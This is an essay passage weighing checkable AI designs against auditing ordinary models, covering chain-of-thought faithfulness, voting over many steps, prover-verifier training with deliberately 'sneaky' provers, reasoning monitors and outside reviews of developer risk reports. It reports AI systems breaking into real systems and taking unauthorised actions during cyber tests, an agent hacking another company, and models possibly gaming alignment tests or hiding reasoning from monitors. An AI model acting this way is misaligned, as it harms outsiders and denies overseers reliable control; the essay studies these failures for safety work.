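Neither experiment tested whether the written steps described how the model reached its answer. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), by Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, almost all at Anthropic, compared three ways of getting a model to show its reasoning. With chain of thought, the model reasons step by step in a single run. With chain-of-thought decomposition, it writes and answers smaller questions, also in a single run. With factored decomposition, separate runs answer the smaller questions without seeing the original, and a final run gets the original question and all the smaller answers. One original question was whether Scooby Doo could fit in a kangaroo's pouch, and the smaller questions included "What type of animal is Scooby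 Doo?" and "How big is an average kangaroo pouch?"

| Measure | Chain of thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Final answers that changed when someone inserted a mistake into the reasoning | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer (percentage points) | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |

With ordinary chain of thought, the model usually gave the same answer even after a mistake in its reasoning, so the answer can't have depended entirely on the written reasoning. Answering the smaller questions in separate runs made the answer depend more on that reasoning and kept the user's suggestion out of those runs. The suggestion could still influence the choice of questions and the final run, which may be why some of the bias remained.

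Factored decomposition lowered accuracy by 4.2 percentage points, which meant about 30 percent more wrong answers. It still beat the 79.7 percent the model scored when it saw worked examples but gave no reasoning of its own. Radhakrishnan and colleagues thought training a model to decompose questions might remove the trade-off. They tested a single model, a relative of Claude 1.3, on 1,200 questions, so the figures are a poor guide to how much accuracy the method would lose today.

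### A million steps without an error

Splitting a task creates more places for it to go wrong, as Dijkstra observed of programs with many parts. Suppose a task has 1,000 steps, a model gets each one right 99 percent of the time, and any mistake ruins the result. The chance of success is then 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000.

Small steps are cheap to repeat, however. If the model tries each step three times and the majority wins, a step fails only when at least two tries are wrong:

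3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

The chance that all 1,000 steps succeed rises to about 74 percent, but this takes three times as much compute. With five tries per step, the chance is 99 percent.

These figures assume the errors are independent. If the model instead always fails on the same 10 steps and never on the other 990, its average error rate is still 1 percent, but it will never finish the task, however many times it tries. The calculation also assumes someone already knows which 1,000 steps to take.

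*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 (1,048,575) moves. Meyerson and colleagues used a separate run of GPT-4.1 mini, a small and inexpensive model, for every move. Each run received the general strategy, the position of the disks and the previous move, and had to return the next move and the resulting position.

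For each move, the system kept asking until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If p is the chance that a vote is right, and all wrong votes go to a single rival, the right answer wins with a probability of

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

where k is the required lead. The table applies this formula to all 1,048,575 moves, with an error rate of 1 percent per vote.

| Required lead | Chance of no errors | Average votes per move |
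|---|---|---|
| 2 | Practically zero | 2.0 |
| 3 | 34% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 98.9% | 4.1 |
| 5 | 99.99% | 5.1 |

Requiring the winning answer to lead by slightly more votes makes errors far less likely, so very long tasks need only a few more votes per step than long ones. GPT-4.1 mini's error rate was well below 1 percent, so a lead of three was enough for the system to make every move correctly.

Voting works here because each run makes only one move. If a run had to produce 100 moves, with a 1 percent chance of error on each, its list would be entirely right only 37 percent of the time. With 1,000 moves, the right list would almost never appear, so it would not win a vote. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the cost grows exponentially with the number of moves per run.

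The errors were not fully independent. Independent errors should have made the first two votes both wrong on one or two moves at most, but this happened on many more when the system accepted long or badly formatted answers. The model seemed to make mistakes in the same places. Discarding answers that were over 750 tokens long or in the wrong format removed some of these shared errors, though one move still needed 18 rounds of voting.

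A short ordinary program can solve this puzzle, and the prompt gave the model the strategy. The experiment therefore shows that a system can carry out a known plan almost indefinitely without an error, but not that it can find the plan. The votes also came from copies of one model, so if that model misunderstood a step, its copies would probably make the same mistake and the wrong answer would win.

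*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) presents a mathematical theory in which dividing a task and cross-checking the parts can bring errors close to zero. It treats the million-step result as an example of the same principle, but the theory concerns local checks that never certify a wrong answer, and a vote can certify one.

Meyerson and colleagues also see a safety benefit, because an agent that sees only one step has little opportunity to pursue a harmful plan and is easier to audit or confine. But a reviewer would still have a million steps to check, however readable each one is. In the Towers of Hanoi, a few lines of code can check whether each move is legal, but few jobs have a rule like that.

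### The legibility tax

A designer can also leave the reasoning in one piece and train the model to write it so that others can check it. To show what happens without such training, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, first rewarded a model from the GPT-4 family only for getting school mathematics problems right. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became almost unintelligible. People with 45 seconds to judge each solution got slower and made more mistakes than with the original model's solutions.

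Their remedy was a contest between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. Each round had two stages:

1. The verifier learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones.
2. The prover practises two roles. When it is "helpful", it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. When it is "sneaky", it earns one for wrong solutions that do.

The next verifier then trained on the sneaky solutions. Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool, and the helpful solutions became easier for people to judge, although no person had rated them during training. By the end, the helpful solutions were as legible as the original model's and more often correct.

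They were still less accurate than solutions from the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this difference a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports roughly 60 percent accuracy for the legible solutions and 80 percent for the others, so the legible ones were wrong twice as often.

Training worked when the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power, but was unstable when it had a ten-thousandth. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read, perhaps because such a verifier can follow arguments that people can't. The method also produces a model skilled at making subtle errors. In a small trial with some design flaws, people got worse at spotting its sneaky solutions as training went on.

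Kim and Lee tried to avoid losing accuracy by using one model to solve problems and another to make the solutions checkable. They trained the solver only to be right, then had a translator rewrite its solutions in a form that a small verifier could check. The solver scored 57.0 percent on school mathematics, and the translated solutions scored 56.9 percent. A single model trained in roughly the way Kirchner and colleagues used scored 22.3 percent. That comparison may exaggerate the benefit, because the single model had no room to think before writing its proof. The models were also small, and Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

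Kim and Lee call a translation "faithful" if it ends with the solver's answer. This is much weaker than the usual meaning, since the translator might reach that answer by an entirely different argument. That may not matter to a reader who only wants to know whether a mathematical answer is right, but the translation doesn't reliably show why the solver chose it. The solver was wrong on 43 percent of the problems, and on those, training penalised the translator for being convincing. Without that penalty, the translator would have learned to write persuasive arguments for wrong answers.

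### Keeping a model's reasoning in words

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can have a monitor read it for signs of misconduct. Some researchers are exploring designs in which the reasoning happens in the model's activations instead. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) describes models that pass their activations through the same layers several times before producing a word. Researchers can decode some text after each pass, but the answer doesn't depend on that text, so they can't test the reasoning by editing the text and seeing whether the answer changes.

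A model's answer may not depend on its written reasoning either. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested single steps in the reasoning of 16 models. In general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18 percent of the steps were necessary for the answer. In OpenAI's o4-mini, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), 74 to 88 percent were necessary on five of six tasks, but only 24 percent on medical questions. Writing more was not enough by itself, since Grok-4's reasoning mode did worse on one task than its ordinary mode.

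A step can be unnecessary without being a pretence. One of the tasks was to judge whether a text was positive or negative, which a good model can do without any reasoning. A model can also recover from a missing step by working it out again. Necessary steps can still be hard to read, and Kirchner and colleagues' prover presumably needed much of its unintelligible working.

A monitor may not need a model's written reasoning to be complete. If the reasoning includes a plan to cheat on a test, the monitor can catch it, even if the text leaves out most of what led to the decision. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues for treating faithfulness and monitorability as separate properties and testing each. OpenAI studied monitorability in December 2025 and described how a developer can replace a large model that reasons briefly with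 a smaller one that reasons for longer. The smaller model can be equally capable and easier to monitor, but it takes more computation to run.

Customers have little evidence for comparing models. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends testing whether a model invents reasons after settling on an answer, writes steps it doesn't need, or hides information in its choice of words. As of November 2026, no leading developer had published results covering all three. Anthropic and OpenAI had reported some tests of faithfulness but used different methods, and Google DeepMind had not reported such tests systematically in its safety framework reports.

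### The case against splitting work

Some insights may not be reachable through small steps. The relay programmers struggled when they had to understand a whole problem before they could improve anything. Meyerson and colleagues were testing only whether their model could follow a strategy, so they gave it one. Reading can also be hard to divide into steps. In one of Ought's film reviews, a paragraph described the heroine's misfortunes. No single sentence revealed much about the quality of the film, but the paragraph as a whole was positive.

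Advocates reply that a system can also divide the task of finding a good division. In a preliminary experiment by Meyerson and colleagues, some agents proposed ways to split a problem and others voted on them. The results on multiplying large numbers were promising, but people have known how to split multiplication for centuries. Advocates also point out that Ought's arguments had no more than about five steps, and that much larger trees might succeed where small ones fail. That is possible, but it makes the idea hard to refute, because a critic can never rule out a larger tree.

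Errors between the steps are a more immediate problem. Reppert and colleagues cite research which found that when a model had answered every smaller question correctly, it still got the original question wrong about 40 percent of the time. Having the model write out its reasoning narrowed this gap, and having it ask itself follow-up questions narrowed it further. For its film reviews, Ought proposed letting critics object in their own words so that they could point out missing evidence, but it hadn't tested this. No proof checker can rule out such gaps in ordinary language, so someone has to judge whether the steps together are enough, and they may need the wider view that splitting the work took away.

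The hardest objection to answer is that systems built from checkable steps may not be able to compete with systems trained end to end. Ought itself concedes that "you could almost always do better through end-to-end training", at least on any one measure. Developers can start with a readable division of the task and then train all the parts together, which raises the final score but gradually strips the parts of their meaning. Image recognition and language processing both began with structured systems that later lost to networks trained as a whole.

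Ought answers that a well-built system could protect itself by rejecting any change that blurred the role of one of its parts. Critics ask why a company under pressure to improve its results would build in such a rule. A better reason for keeping the parts separate may be that engineers can reuse, replace and improve them one at a time, as they do with ordinary software. But a program with thousands of readable parts can be harder to predict than a single network with a clearly stated goal, so some critics would rather devote limited human attention to stating the goal well.

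Kim and Lee's translator points to a compromise, in which a solver trained on outcomes finds the answer and a separate readable argument lets others check it. This works well for a mathematics problem, because a sound argument proves the answer correct however it was found. It works much less well for a 30-year forecast, because nobody can check the outcome in time to train the solver, and a persuasive argument written afterwards gives little reason to believe the forecast.

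## Choosing between a checkable design and auditing an ordinary model

How much a buyer should give up for a checkable design depends partly on what they could establish by auditing an ordinary model, while giving up less. Anthropic has let outsiders review its audits, and the reviewers' findings give a fair idea of what auditing can and can't do today.

### How far auditing reaches now

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing goals their developers didn't intend. Most of the argument's eight claims give one of three reasons: a model may lack the skill to do serious harm unnoticed, it may have no inclination to, or safeguards may stop it in time. Anthropic also says it could be wrong, for example if models recognise tests more often than it believes or if their abilities change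 suddenly as they grow.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates leading AI models, reviewed this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the document and call their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of the models' training or Anthropic's safeguards.

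They also called the document "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence suggested.

Reassurance that relies on a model's limits gets weaker as models become more capable. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) relied partly on such limits when it agreed that catastrophic risk was low. A year later, in November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk was low, but considered it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

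By 2026 METR had much better access at Anthropic, but readers of its reports did not. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic described the new arrangement as "employee-like" and argued that some safety evidence is too sensitive to publish, so outsiders should see it and report their conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Researchers at both organisations had seen that evidence and were still very unsure how to interpret it. Everyone else has to trust METR's judgement, whereas if a design comes with a formal proof, anyone can rerun the proof checker.

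Searching records of what models have done is more straightforward, but an auditor can look in the wrong place. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had reached the internet during cybersecurity tests, and found three break-ins to real systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the scan missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts for signs such as web addresses, and had Claude read the 9.2 million that were flagged. It found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is good evidence about break-ins that leave a web address behind, but weaker evidence about misconduct that leaves no such trace.

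Safeguards can fail unnoticed too. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers. The commentary also notes that Anthropic had raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low".

Auditors may also lose one of their most useful sources, the model's written reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of a predecessor. Anthropic's interpretability team, which once aimed mainly to understand fully how networks work, now prioritises monitoring activations and tracing the causes of bad behaviour.

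*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that people are talking about auditing before the science can support it. Developers rarely make standard claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. A model may do well on an alignment test simply because its training taught it to pass such tests.

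### Evidence that ordinary neurons are readable

The case for redesigning networks would be weaker if auditors could read ordinary ones. Cammarata, who estimates that 90 percent of neurons have one main job, bases part of the argument on InceptionV1, an image network that helped convince researchers that networks were tangled. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer could be interpreted. Cammarata retrained it at the same size and on the same data, but with architectural improvements that engineers had since adopted to help deep layers learn. After that, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

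If that result holds up elsewhere, ordinary good engineering may already provide some of the benefits of a checkable design. Cammarata also offers a reason why the patterns that a neuron in a language model responds to look less related than they are. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then came to respond to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last of these patterns would call them unrelated.

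In the companion study, Tigges and colleagues tested whether descriptions of neurons predict their activations. They had AI agents experiment on neurons and write a short description of each. Given only the description, another model could tell text that activated the neuron from random text 95 percent of the time. Replacing a switched-off neuron's activations with the model's predictions undid 73 percent of the damage that such predictions could have repaired. That result covers strong activations, which account for most of a neuron's effect; weak ones are harder to describe.

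Shone and Dunlap addressed a different worry, that a neuron's output might mean different things in early and late layers. They moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the meaning stayed roughly the same across most of the network. They also found that a model usually gets a fact wrong only after someone changes many neurons, most of which stand for concepts related to the fact. An auditor can therefore read how a model recalls a fact, but only by reading many neurons.

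Critics have questioned both the measurements and their relevance. inneratom-ai found that grouping tokens by similarity made the neurons in two mixture-of-experts models look almost as selective as the model's own router did, so part of the apparent selectivity came from sorting the text. This may not apply to the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, because its router depends less on the token itself. Counting the always-available neurons, which the original test had left alone, raised the share of neurons kept from about 8 to 18 percent.

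The amount of reading is also a problem. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about 286,000 neurons for each token to keep its loss within the limit. A person who spent one second on each neuron would need more than three days per token. AI agents could do this much faster, but the auditor would then have to check the agents' work.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praises the research but recalls that interpretability was supposed to help people anticipate unexpected behaviour, including on inputs unlike the training data. A description that correctly predicts when a neuron fires on familiar text may not do that. The post also points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the techniques work on their unpublished designs.

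### Connections that do nothing

Even with a perfect list of neurons, an auditor would still have to work out how they affect one another. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, examined this in a one-layer model with 2.9 million weights. They converted its neurons' activations into more readable features. They then listed every connection from a token or position to a feature, from a token, position or feature to a possible next token, and between the tokens and positions that attention compares. There were about 331 million connections, roughly a hundred times the number of weights in the original model.

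Many of these connections are interference. They do nothing useful and exist only because everything shares the same list of 256 numbers. When the model completes "ACETYLCHOLINE", it has to predict "E" after the token "IN". But the largest direct connection from "IN" leads to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. Other parts of the model outweigh this connection. An auditor who relied on the largest connections would misunderstand what the model had learned.

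Turner and colleagues measured each connection's effect on the output, not just its size. This let them remove the least influential 70 percent of connections while raising the loss by only 0.01, on a model whose training loss was about 3.33. Removing 85 percent raised the loss by 0.07. The most influential connections nearly always improved predictions.

That is encouraging, but 30 percent of 331 million is still about 99 million connections, for a model small enough to run on a phone. Cutting the connections down to the number of weights in the original model badly damaged performance. Nearly half of the connections in a random sample improved predictions on average, so Turner and colleagues doubt that a better way of ranking connections would help much. They hope a different set of features would leave fewer connections to read. Until someone finds such a set, an auditor can understand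 many parts of an ordinary model but won't have a readable account of the whole.

These findings matter most to a designer who wants explanations. Readable neurons reduce the advantage of sparse or concept-based networks, because an auditor can now get some of the same insight without the extra training compute. The findings do little for someone who needs a proof covering every input or has to show that a capability is absent. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the unlearning methods they tested seemed to hide hazardous knowledge in a finished model instead of removing it.

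### Who would pay for a checkable design

If a design needs more compute, this matters to its developer largely because competitors don't have the same requirement. Suppose the leading developers' effective compute, which reflects both more chips and better methods, grows fourfold every year. A developer whose design needs k times the compute is then ln k / ln 4 years behind.

| Design | Compute multiplier | Time behind competitors |
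|---|---|---|
| Removable modules, after deletion | 1.05 | 13 days |
| Sparse attention added to a trained model | 1.3 | 2 months |
| ParityTransformer | 8 | 18 months |
| OpenAI's sparse models | 100 to 1,000 | 3.3 to 5 years |

The multipliers come from models much smaller than today's best, so the delays are only illustrative. But they explain why a single developer might choose removable modules and would be unlikely to choose a fully sparse model. If every developer accepted the same multiplier, all would be delayed but would keep their relative positions. That would require an agreement, and ARIA now thinks an agreement on gatekeepers is less likely to be reached in time.

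Besides competition, another obstacle is that much of the harm from a faulty system falls on other people. Suppose a checkable design costs an extra $10 million a year and lowers the annual chance of a $2 billion accident from 2 percent to 1 percent. It prevents $20 million of expected damage each year, so it is worth building. But if the developer would pay only a quarter of the damages, the design saves it just $5 million a year on average, and the developer is better off with the ordinary design.

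Liability law can give manufacturers a reason to choose a checkable design. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, in products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for an injured person to prove a defect, and a defect is likely, the court must presume there was one unless the manufacturer can show otherwise. A manufacturer with a proof of what its system can't do will find it easier to rebut that presumption than one with an opaque network and test results.

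Other recent pressure favours auditing. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, companies including Anthropic pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, which they can do with an ordinary model. American legislation is unsettled. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes a leaked bill drafted by Anthropic as stronger than the rival Frontier Act in some ways and weaker in others. He doubts that the bill would be better than nothing, given how much state law it would override.

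Developers have accepted some delay when alarmed. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reported that OpenAI said in August it would slow model development and overhaul its research and training systems, after an agent it was testing hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Cotra says OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported slowing some training to improve safety. A company that accepts such a delay after an incident could in principle accept a similar one to build a checkable design, but so far these companies have used the time to work on ordinary models.

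Buyers have paid for proofs when a single fault could be disastrous and the software was small enough to specify, as DARPA did for its helicopter. The three decisions below differ mainly in how closely they resemble that case.

### An insulin pump

An insulin pump might read a patient's blood sugar every five minutes and decide how much insulin to give. Its maker needs a claim that covers every input, such as that the pump never gives more than 3 units in an hour and gives none while the sensor reads below 70. Only a proof can establish that, as with the cap on hospital doses.

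The best choice is a mixed design. An ordinary neural network, which can stay opaque, proposes each dose, and a short program with a machine-checked proof enforces the two limits. When the program rejects a dose, it should usually fall back on a rate that the doctor has set rather than stop delivering insulin, because a person with type 1 diabetes who gets no insulin can become dangerously ill within a day.

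The maker might also want to claim that the patient's blood sugar will never fall too low. That claim requires a world model of how the patient's body responds to insulin, meals and exercise. A small network trained with a certificate could support the claim for a stated range of patients, but covering every patient might force the pump to give most of them too little insulin.

Compute is hardly a constraint here. A controller with 10,000 weights does about 10,000 multiplications every five minutes. With a compute multiplier of 100 it would do a million, which a cheap processor can finish in under a second. The main loss is in treatment. If the program overrides 2 percent of doses and the preset rate is 70 percent as good as the network's choice, patients lose 0.6 percent of the benefit. That loss is small compared with the value of ruling out a fatal overdose by software error. The proof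 takes skilled labour, but the program may have only a few hundred lines, compared with 8,700 in the seL4 kernel.

The maker still has to do a lot of testing. If the sensor is stuck at 180 while the patient's blood sugar falls to 50, the pump can meet both of its guarantees and still cause harm. Only trials on patients can show how often that happens, and a doctor has to decide whether 3 units an hour is a sensible limit for a particular child.

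### A credit score

A bank that refuses a loan needs an accurate explanation of why. American law entitles the applicant to the specific main reasons and forbids the bank from deciding on grounds such as race or sex. A plausible explanation of an opaque model isn't enough, because it could be wrong, and an applicant who acts on it might pay off the wrong debt.

The data is mostly a table of meaningful columns, so an additive model is the natural choice. Additive models have matched opaque ones on many such tables. The designer can also require a column's curve to only rise or only fall, which guarantees that another missed payment never improves anyone's score.

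The bank can calculate how much accuracy it should give up for readability. Suppose it makes 100,000 loans a year and loses $6,000 on each default. If an opaque model would lower the default rate from 4.0 to 3.9 percent, it would prevent 100 defaults and save $600,000, or $6 per loan. The disputes, staff time and legal risk it adds could easily cost more. Lowering the rate by a full percentage point would save $6 million. Before giving up readability for that, the bank should find out which pattern accounts for the opaque model's advantage. It may be a combination of two columns that the additive model could include as an extra term.

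An opaque model can still prepare inputs for a checkable one. For example, a language model could read an applicant's bank statements and fill in columns such as "months overdrawn in the past year", which the additive model then uses. The applicant can check each entry against the statements. The columns should hold whole numbers, because finer values could carry hidden information, as they do in concept bottlenecks.

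Auditors have to check for problems that don't appear in the curves. A postcode may stand in for race. If two columns carry nearly the same information, training can divide the influence between them almost arbitrarily, which makes the stated reasons less dependable. The bank also never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it can tell little from its records about whether it was wrong to refuse them. It could find out by approving a small random sample of borderline applicants.

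### A general-purpose assistant

Users of an assistant like Claude or ChatGPT would like to know that it will never deceive them or help anyone do serious harm. None of the designs in the earlier sections can support that claim, because nobody can specify it and it would have to hold in every conversation. But the developer can divide out parts of the claim and choose a design for each.

A gate can limit what the assistant does outside the conversation, such as by refusing any payment over $100 without the user's approval. The simplest gates are worth having even without a proof. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. The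 institute had deliberately left internet access on, which was its standard practice at the time but no longer is. Cutting off that access protects outsiders even if no one understands why the model acted as it did.

**Programs.** When a user asks for code with a clear specification, the assistant can deliver a proof along with it.

Putting detailed knowledge of, say, dangerous viruses in a removable module could support a claim that the public version of a model lacks it. Redesign has its clearest advantage over auditing here, because unlearning often only hides what a model knows. But nobody has yet shown that this works for a model with dangerous abilities.

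The developer has to rely on auditing to check whether the assistant is honest, including tests, monitors that read its reasoning and activations, and searches of its past conversations. Readable neurons should make auditing work better. A monitor with a tenth as many weights as the assistant would add very roughly a tenth to the running cost if it read everything the assistant reads and writes.

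A developer acting alone could probably accept a multiplier of 1.05 to 1.3, or a delay of up to about two months on the assumptions above. A multiplier of 8 would be realistic only if rules also imposed it on competitors. The developer could accept more for an assistant that does only safety research inside the company.

Assurance about assistants will therefore come mostly from auditing, and METR agrees that today's risk is low mainly because of what the models can't yet do. If a developer's next model is too capable for that reason to hold, the developer can still limit what it does. It could let the model write programs that come with proofs and take actions that a gate can check, and have a person approve everything else. These limits would make the model less useful, but the developer could relax them one at a time as the evidence improved.
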